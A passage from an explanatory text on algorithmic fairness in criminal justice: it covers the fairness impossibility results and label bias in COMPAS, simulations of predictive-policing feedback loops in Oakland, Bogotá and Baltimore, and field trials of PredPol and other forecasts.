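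The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Call the average score a for people with the outcome and b for people without it, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. The average of a calibrated score equals the group's base rate, so

p = pa + (1 − p)b, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a).

The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The last step fails only when prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. The theorem also applies to people who estimate risk. In its approximate version, a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

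*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a broader result that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal flagging conflict when base rates differ. One trivial exception is a tool that flags people at random, which has equal error rates and equal flagging but is useless.

How badly the criteria conflict depends on accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows this for a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. The score's gaps between groups in calibration and in average scores, suitably weighted, add up to its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread between the groups. A more accurate score therefore has a smaller total, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one criterion to another. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't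 rule out large gaps.

### How the spread of risk affects error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Suppose a tool predicts everyone's risk exactly and flags people whose risk is 50% or more. Two groups of 1,000 people both have a base rate of 50%, but risk is spread differently within each group.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risks | Half at 90%, half at 10% | Half at 60%, half at 40% |
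| People flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated and applies the same standard to everyone, yet its false positive rate is four times as high in group D. Error rates include people far from the threshold, so they reflect the spread of risk in each group as well as the standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. To test whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to both groups, one has to look at people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold.

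A gap in false positive rates may therefore mean that one group faces a lower threshold, that its risks are spread differently, or that the tool has worse information about it. These causes can overlap because the spread of estimated risks depends on the tool's inputs. With better records, the tool might distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people in group D as clearly as it does in group C.

Corbett-Davies and Goel tested whether worse information explained the gap in Broward County. Their own model of rearrest for violent crime had an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by blurring the difference between the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants, but this lowered the AUROC for Black defendants to 0.57, barely better than guessing.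 They also describe how the false positive rate could fall without anyone benefiting. If police began arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, the number of wrongly detained people would stay the same while the number of defendants who don't reoffend grew.

Calibration has a similar weakness. If the tool ignored the differences among people in group C, it would score them all at 50%. That score would be calibrated, but the tool would now flag everyone, including 500 people whose real risk is 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. An auditor who finds that a score is calibrated still has to check whether the developer left out information that would have helped one group.

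### When the base rates come from arrests

The impossibility results hold for any outcome the auditor uses, but that outcome may be the wrong one. The COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of arrest, which can differ from rates of offending because of label bias.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, and the recorded base rates will seem to explain that group's higher false positive rate. But the actual base rates of reoffending are equal, and the score is miscalibrated for reoffending because people with the same score reoffend at different rates in the two groups.

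Chouldechova describes the use of arrests to measure reoffending as a key limitation of the COMPAS analysis. American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures the paper cites, so some defendants with no new arrest had probably reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believed to be less distorted. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. But Fogliato and colleagues found that, even for violent crime, racial gaps in the chance of arrest vary in size and direction with the type of offence. The true gap in violent reoffending could therefore be larger or smaller than the recorded one. Anyone who uses base rates to justify unequal errors needs evidence about offending that doesn't come from arrests.

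The tool may also influence the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people whose behavior depends partly on how an algorithm will classify them. The impossibility results still hold in this model, but the base rates depend in part on the tool.

### What researchers recommend

Corbett-Davies and Goel favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. They set the threshold by weighing the benefit of preventing crime against the harm of detention. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining one person does harm, detention is worthwhile when the risk is above 25%, whatever the defendant's race. In the Broward data, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures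 the other way round, which contradicts its explanation that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue this would harm both groups. Some white defendants would be jailed needlessly, and Black communities would suffer more crime, since most victims of violence know the offender. The argument depends on the risks being measured well and on errors doing the same harm to everyone. They accept that detention might do more social harm when the defendant is Black, which could justify a different threshold.

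The case for equal error rates starts with the people the tool misclassifies. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who don't reoffend differs between the two groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and a penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who didn't.

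The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how philosophers disagree about which measure expresses fairness. Hedden defends calibration, because without it the same score indicates different levels of risk for different groups. Babic and Johnson King think a fair decision-maker should care equally about each group, and treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In Broward County there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. This ratio also depends on how risk is spread within each group, so it can differ between groups even when the same threshold applies to both. Lazar and Stone object to a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group only if the developer could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions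 for others. Their test is more practical because it concerns an error that someone could fix.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to choosing between these measures at all. A perfect risk score would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. But if Black defendants reoffend more often because of past and present discrimination, courts using that score would still jail them at a higher rate. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that produce the difference in risk and the harm that follows from a high score. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that discrimination contributes to the difference, but deny that this makes an accurate estimate unfair. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what courts should do with an accurate estimate, which no measure of error can settle.

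Green has since developed this approach in a book, *Algorithmic Realism*. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Green describes building a model to help Memphis decide which properties needed investment, then finding that the city lacked the money to act on it. Other tools score well on accuracy and fairness but fail because staff misunderstand them. Narayanan (2025) takes a similar view in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, and asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap, given that it helps to jail people for crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan still regards unequal error rates as a useful warning that the wider system may discriminate, but doesn't think developers should force a model to equalize them.

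Judging a tool by its effects is difficult in practice because someone has to choose a threshold before people start using it, and most of the effects appear only afterward.

### Punitive and helpful decisions

The choice of measure depends on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing false positive rates for detention, because a false positive is a person in jail who would not have offended, and the same reasoning applies to a police stop or search. It recommends comparing false negative rates, which is the same as comparing sensitivity, for a medical screening test that leads to a second look, since the main harm is missing someone who is ill. This comparison also suits a programme that offers extra care. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold, because an uncalibrated score can't guide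 treatment.

Supporters of a single threshold object to equalising error rates in both settings. When a decision is punitive, equalising false positive rates can mean jailing lower-risk people from one group while releasing higher-risk people from another. When it offers help, equalising sensitivity can mean giving a scarce place to a patient with a 40% risk while refusing one with a 60% risk. These objections are strong when the risk estimates are accurate, but much weaker when the scores are based on a biased label, because the person with the lower score may then have the higher risk.

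Equal flagging is harder to defend in either setting if the groups' true base rates differ. Chouldechova considers it better suited to hiring and admissions. The measure helps auditors most when separate evidence, such as a survey, suggests that two groups commit an offence or need care equally often. A large difference in flagging is then a reason to suspect the label.

The same kind of score can be used to decide whom to support or whom to detain. American federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to focus efforts to reduce reoffending on high-risk people. A false positive there may bring someone support they didn't need, while in a bail hearing it could put them in jail.

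## Simulations of patrols that learn from their own records

Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so a forecast that directs their patrols also affects the records used for the next forecast. This feedback loop is hard to measure in a real city because police records leave out crimes that nobody reported or discovered. In a simulation, researchers can set the amount of crime in each area, let a forecast direct imaginary patrols, and compare where the patrols go with where the crime occurs.

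### The PredPol forecast

PredPol, whose maker later took the name Geolitica, borrowed its formula from research on earthquakes, where one shock makes aftershocks more likely. The reasoning is that burglars return to streets they know and gang attacks provoke retaliation. For each box on the map, the predicted crime rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over the earlier crimes on record there, at times tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime is expected to trigger, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 crimes a day to the predicted rate at first, half that after a week, and almost nothing after a month.

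Police records are the formula's only input. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that it therefore predicts where police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens. The analogy with earthquakes fails here because seismographs pick up an earthquake wherever it strikes, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes, but police find some crimes only because a patrol was nearby. These discovered incidents depend directly on where the forecast sends officers, unlike reported incidents, which residents report to the police.

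### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known simulation in 2016. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police records. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes the method. They divided the city into squares 150 metres wide and combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population of Oakland to estimate how many users lived in each square. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug-crime records to see which squares it would select for patrols.

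Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. However, police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Following those records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, concludes that the software would have sent officers back to places they were already over-policing.

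To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance each day that officers would discover extra crime in a targeted square. The algorithm then assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the squares it had already targeted.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the argument applies to any crime that police record unevenly, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Isaac adds that, in emails to the San Francisco police, a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the software's predictions. But drug crime is an unusually favourable case for the argument, because a drug sale has no victim to call the police. The study also used none of PredPol's actual forecasts, as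 The Markup (2021) observed.

The first result deserves more weight than the second. It shows that the algorithm reproduces a pattern in real records that disagrees with an outside measure of drug use. The second result depends on the researchers' assumption that the added 20% of crime would appear only where the algorithm had sent patrols, so it illustrates how a feedback loop could work but doesn't measure how strong one is.

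### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B, so they could prove what happens. They represented the police records as an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B.

1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and its colour decides where the officer goes.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate there, λ_A or λ_B.
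3. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If not, it goes back alone.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the original split persists. The two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates had been equal, the first area's share of patrols in the model would very probably have settled between 58% and 65%, although the correct share was 50%.

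If the rates differ, even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let x be B's current share of the balls. The probability that the next ball added belongs to B is

xλ_B / [xλ_B + (1 − x)λ_A],

which is greater than x whenever λ_B is greater than λ_A. Take crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B has 52.4% of the crime. When the officer divides time equally, 52.4% of new records come from B, which is correct. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it receives 54.8% of new ones, and when it has 90% it receives 90.8%. B's share keeps rising on average, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit all patrols go to B.

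The theorem gives the final state but not how quickly patrols approach it, and with rates this close they approach it very slowly. On average, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power of 1.1. For patrols to move from an even split to 90% in B, the number of recorded crimes in A would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The shift is faster when the rates are further apart. It is also faster when the forecast discards old records, because each new record is then a larger share of the total.

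For their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They used the drug-use estimates to set the true rates at 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. They ran the model 1,000 times for 1,000 days each, and it converged on sending 100% of patrols to the first area.

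### What residents' reports change

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. Incidents reported by the public add balls for both areas every day, wherever the officer goes, so neither area can disappear from the records. But incidents discovered by officers still add extra balls for the area with more patrols, which pulls the estimate away from the correct share.

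To calculate the result, suppose that reports and discoveries both follow the true crime rates, and give them weights w_r and w_d. The urn settles where A's share of new balls equals its share of existing ones:

x = (w_r λ_A + w_d λ_A x) / [w_r(λ_A + λ_B) + w_d(λ_A x + λ_B(1 − x))],

where x is now A's share. The first term in the numerator comes from reports and doesn't depend on x. The second comes from patrols and does. Solving the equation gives these shares of patrols for the area with more crime:

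| Areas compared | Correct share | Discovered incidents only | Equal weights | 6 discovered for every 80 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Oakland's two areas with the most records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Oakland's top area and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% | 61.8% |

Ensign and colleagues are right that reports reduce the effect without removing it. But when reports are accurate and make up most of the records, the remaining error in the urn model is less than one percentage point. A runaway loop is therefore a much greater danger for drug offences and other crimes that police mostly discover on their own than for burglary or robbery.

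Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. It behaved less smoothly than the urn, and its predictions fluctuated wildly between runs. It seemed to remain vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

### Discarding records to break the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the software's inputs without changing the software itself. Before training the model, the department discards some of the incidents police discover, removing a larger share from areas they patrol more often. With two areas, the chance of discarding an incident equals the share of patrols sent to the area where it was discovered.

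If A and B have the same crime rate but the officer spends 90% of days in A, the officer will discover nine times as many incidents there as in B. The filter discards 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves equal numbers. In general, new records from A arrive in proportion to λ_A × x × (1 − x) and those from B in proportion to λ_B × (1 − x) × x. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records grow in the ratio of the true crime rates. In simulations with the filter, both the urn and PredPol moved towards the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts were still noisy.

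One drawback is that the department in the example would discard 82% of its discovered incidents, or 98% with a 99-to-1 split. It could instead keep every incident and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey statisticians do with people who were more likely to be sampled.

The repair also assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every area. The filter corrects for how often police visit an area, but not for what they do there. Suppose the model learned only from discovered incidents, and officers in A stopped twice as many people as officers in B and so discovered twice as much of the crime. The repaired model would then send 67% of patrols to A even if crime were equal in the two areas.

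Crime reports may also depend on policing. Isaac cites a study of large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. If extra patrols encourage people to call, reports become part of the feedback loop. Police violence may have the opposite effect, leaving crime unrecorded in the neighbourhoods where relations with the police are worst.

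### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

In answer to the Oakland study, the forecasting company PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their crime data came from victims' reports. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether these choices of data were enough to avoid bias.

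The researchers used a survey that asked about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime that year and, if so, whether they had told the police. They generated artificial crimes with a process like PredPol's and removed some so that each district's level of victimisation matched the survey. They then removed the share of crimes that victims in each district had not reported, trained forecasts on the rest, and compared the predicted hot spots with the true ones. The conditions favoured the forecast, because a similar model had generated the crimes.

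Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts with medium or high crime and high reporting. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and victims report 20% of them, while another has 60 and victims report 50%. The police hear of 20 in the first and 30 in the second, so the safer district looks more dangerous. Akpinar and colleagues found the same problem with a simple moving average of past crime counts, so it came from the records rather than from a particular algorithm.

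No patrols in the simulation responded to the forecasts, so this bias can arise without a feedback loop, and Ensign and colleagues' filter would not remove it. The concern was practical for Bogotá, because Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already built a forecast of this kind for the city and described its deployment there in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018).

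A department could divide each district's reports by its reporting rate, which would recover the 100 and 60 robberies in the example, but the rates are hard to get. Even the Bogotá survey has only about 530 people per district, and only the victims among them can say whether they reported a crime. The US national survey has published rates for urban, suburban and rural areas but not for neighbourhoods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a newer method that uses only crime records to find areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar areas. The method can help identify areas to investigate, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

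The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which 44% of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported to the police, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. Predominantly Black neighbourhoods therefore may not always report less.

### Three methods in Baltimore

Police departments mapped crime hot spots long before they bought forecasting software, so a fair test of the software has to compare it with those maps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Baltimore, whose police began using predictive models around 2018. It compares PredPol with two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on about a year's. Both maps estimate the density of crime by placing a smooth bump over each recorded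 incident and adding up the bumps.

The researchers ran each method in eight settings, covering every combination of three choices:

- 40 or 400 officers;
- discovered incidents alone, or discovered incidents plus a random 40% of all crimes as reports;
- all types of crime, or aggravated assault alone.

Each simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019, and the researchers averaged 20 runs per setting. On the first day, a method placed officers using the full crime history. The simulation then randomly selected which of the crimes in the city's records for that day the officers discovered. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of discovering each crime there, two had 75%, and k officers had 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The simulation added the discovered and reported crimes to the records, and the method placed officers for the next day.

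The study measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers discovered. It measured racial fairness by comparing Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of patrols, and their share of patrols relative to their share of crime. It used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly patrols were spread across individual neighbourhoods.

PredPol did best on average and was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in six settings when the researchers took crime into account and in five when they didn't. The one-month map spread patrols most unevenly in all eight settings.

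In further runs with reporting rates from 0 to 60%, PredPol discovered 27.5% more crime than the one-month map but only 4.6% more than the one-year map. Most of its lead in accuracy over the one-month map may therefore have come from using a longer history. PredPol's racial gap, relative to crime, was about 5% smaller than the one-month map's and 10% smaller than the one-year map's.

PredPol's bias also tended to grow. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each gap widened during the 300 days.

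| Gap | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that PredPol might become the less fair and less accurate choice over a longer period, but support for this projection is mixed. At other reporting rates, PredPol mostly kept its advantage in average fairness and accuracy, but the one-month map's bias grew faster than PredPol's on two of the four measures. The clearest result is that inequality between neighbourhoods grew slowest with the one-year map.

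PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it included all crimes. With all crimes, PredPol often sent more than their share of patrols to Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White, but also to Sandtown-Winchester, which is mostly Black. One likely reason for the drift towards White neighbourhoods is that they accounted for much more of the crime in the worst-affected areas when the data included every type. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most simulations.

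The racial gap narrowed in some settings, but the improvement may not have lasted. In every such case, patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. The gap shrank as patrols approached equality and could then have reopened in the opposite direction.

### A second study, of Baltimore and Chicago

Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, also found that the direction of bias varies. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The GAN was trained on a month of crime locations and then chose 60 places for patrols. In the simulation, an officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85% chance of detecting it.

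The researchers divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents. In Baltimore the average ratio was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. In Chicago in 2022 it was 0.22. The 2019 figure is so large because almost no crimes involving White residents were detected in some months, which meant dividing by a number close to zero. The average difference between the two rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points.

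There are more serious reasons to give these numbers little weight. The paper reports a ratio of about 0.08 for Baltimore in 2019 in its test of different settings and 0.51 in its test of a correction for bias, yet both figures and the earlier 15,714 appear to describe the same basic set-up. It also counts 264 simulation results, but its design produces 88. Crimes that the patrols detect never enter the next month's training data, although Barman and Barman present the results as evidence of a runaway loop. The study examines how a model copies one month's crime pattern, whereas Semsar and colleagues follow what happens when patrols change the records.

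Barman and Barman tried to correct the gap in detection rates by replacing 30% of the training data with artificial crimes divided equally between racial groups. The detection rate rose from 3.4% to 4.9% for Black residents and fell from 6.7% to 1.6% for White residents, which reversed the gap instead of closing it. When the number of officers is fixed, sending more patrols to one area leaves fewer for others.

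### What the simulations leave out

A simulation can isolate a mechanism by holding everything else fixed, but the size of the effect depends on the assumptions. The Baltimore study probably overstates the feedback loop. It gives a single officer a 50% chance of discovering any crime in the neighbourhood, including thefts and burglaries that no patrol would see. If police at the scene account for only about 6% of reported crimes, discovered incidents influence real forecasts much less than they do in the simulation.

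Like any check against the same records, the study may also miss bias that was in them from the start. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. They also used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so the problem found in Bogotá could not arise in the study. The Oakland and Bogotá simulations are stronger in this respect because they used surveys to estimate true crime.

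It is also hard to separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of having few officers. Semsar and colleagues discuss a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which hot spots formed even when crime was spread at random. Chapman and colleagues blamed PredPol's assumptions, but their simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas. Even if the algorithm had rated every area the same, ten areas would have received all the patrols, and the crimes police discovered there could then have produced the hot spots.

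None of the simulations of Oakland, Bogotá, Baltimore and Chicago allows patrols to prevent crime, which is the main reason for sending them. Deterrence could weaken the feedback loop or reverse it. Suppose a patrol discovers two crimes that nobody would have reported and prevents one that would have been reported. The area gains one record and looks more dangerous. If the patrol instead prevents three crimes that would have been reported, the area loses one record and looks safer, so police who follow the forecast will send officers elsewhere. The outcome depends on the type of crime and on what officers do, and measuring it requires field evidence, such as randomised trials.

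*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, separates actual victimisation from reports to the police, and makes reporting depend on trust in institutions. It can therefore represent a reform that increases police records because more people come forward, while crime stays the same. In the model, patrols reduce crime in hot spots but can push some of it into other areas. Richer models like this one require more assumptions about how people respond to the police, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

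## Field trials and records of predictive policing

Researchers have used randomised trials and audits of records to find out whether patrols that follow a forecast prevent crime, and whom those patrols arrest. In a trial, researchers randomly choose which days or districts get the forecast, so a later difference in crime is unlikely to come from an earlier difference between the groups. In an audit, they examine forecasts that police have already received, and can cover many more places.

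### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes this test of the crime-forecasting method that PredPol sold, which was adapted from earthquake models.

1. Each day, the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately marked boxes 150 metres wide where they expected burglaries, car thefts or thefts from vehicles. Each chose 20 boxes per shift.
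2. A random number decided which of the two maps officers received for the next 24 hours.
3. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds.
4. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare and logged when they entered and left.

This produced 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days. The researchers also ran silent trials, in which a tool makes predictions about live cases but staff don't see the predictions. Patrols then can't act on a prediction and prevent the crime it forecasts. In Kent, England, no officer saw either map. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers had the other method's map.

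| Area | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm was clearly more accurate, but the Los Angeles analyst's predictions were a weak baseline. A map that counted the past week's crimes would have caught 2.9% of crimes in Southwest. The algorithm used a full year of records, and 62% of its boxes were still in place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. It seems to have done well mainly by finding places where crime persisted. A simple map of the past year's crimes might have achieved much of the gain, as it did in the Baltimore simulations, but the trial compared the algorithm only with maps of the past three and seven days.

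To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average level of patrol, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. On analyst days, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

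These results don't establish that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts', because the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. Each estimate may also be biased, because the trial randomized which map officers got but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have more spare time on days when fewer people call the police, so days with more patrol could have less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

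Comparing whole days avoids this problem because the days were assigned at random. The paper's counts, adjusted for the unequal number of algorithm and analyst days in North Hollywood, show about 1% less crime on algorithm days, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analysts did, but weak evidence that using its forecasts reduced crime.

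The researchers also had a financial interest in the result. Two had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board. The researchers projected that the forecasts could save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year, but only compared with not patrolling the boxes at all. The same calculation gives $8.2 million for the analysts' maps.

### Who was arrested on algorithm days

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) counted arrests in the same trial. The table shows the sum of their figures for the three divisions, with North Hollywood's adjusted to equal numbers of days.

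| Arrests | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people, inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
| White people, inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |
| All three groups, inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| All three groups, whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. If the map did not affect the mix, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 70% of the time for whole divisions and 40% of the time inside the boxes.

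The result for whole divisions is a weak test of the map's effect because it mostly covers arrests that the map had little to do with. Only 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 49% on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days. With so few arrests, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real shift of that size.

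Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. The number of arrests per reported crime was about the same for both maps in two divisions, and lower for the algorithm in the third. Their explanation is reasonable, but people in those places still saw more arrests.

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests", but this goes further than their comparison allows. The analysts and the algorithm both relied on the department's crime records. If both maps sent officers to Black neighbourhoods too often, the racial mix of arrests would be the same whichever map officers used that day, and the trial would not detect the bias. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on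 stops and searches, and only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public end in an arrest.

The trial also could not measure a feedback loop. The map in use could change from one day to the next, so whatever officers found on an algorithm day entered the records behind both maps. A loop that took years to build up would affect both arms equally, and no division took part for more than eight months.

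Another 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders did look at where patrols would go. According to The Markup, the study found that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, though this made the predictions less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, with its chief executive saying the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

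### Shreveport, Philadelphia and other trials

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tested it in 2012. RAND, which evaluated the trial, had no stake in the software. The department randomly chose three of six districts to receive maps highlighting 400-foot-wide squares where the model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups paid officers overtime to work on property crime, so the main planned difference was the map.

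Property crime fell by 11% in the districts with forecasts and 7% in the others, compared with the same months a year earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 30%, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The trial also departed from its plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and overtime on the programme fell from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December. In two of the districts, crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months, when officers worked the most hours. RAND warns against reading much into this drop, because it came from one of many later analyses and gaps at least as large had appeared in earlier years. Officers looking at a new map remarked that they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued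 the extra time to talk to residents more than the forecasts.

The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment tested what officers should do with a forecast. It randomly divided 20 police districts among four conditions:

- officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call;
- a marked police car patrolled the predicted areas;
- plain-clothes officers patrolled them in an unmarked car;
- policing continued as usual, without the software.

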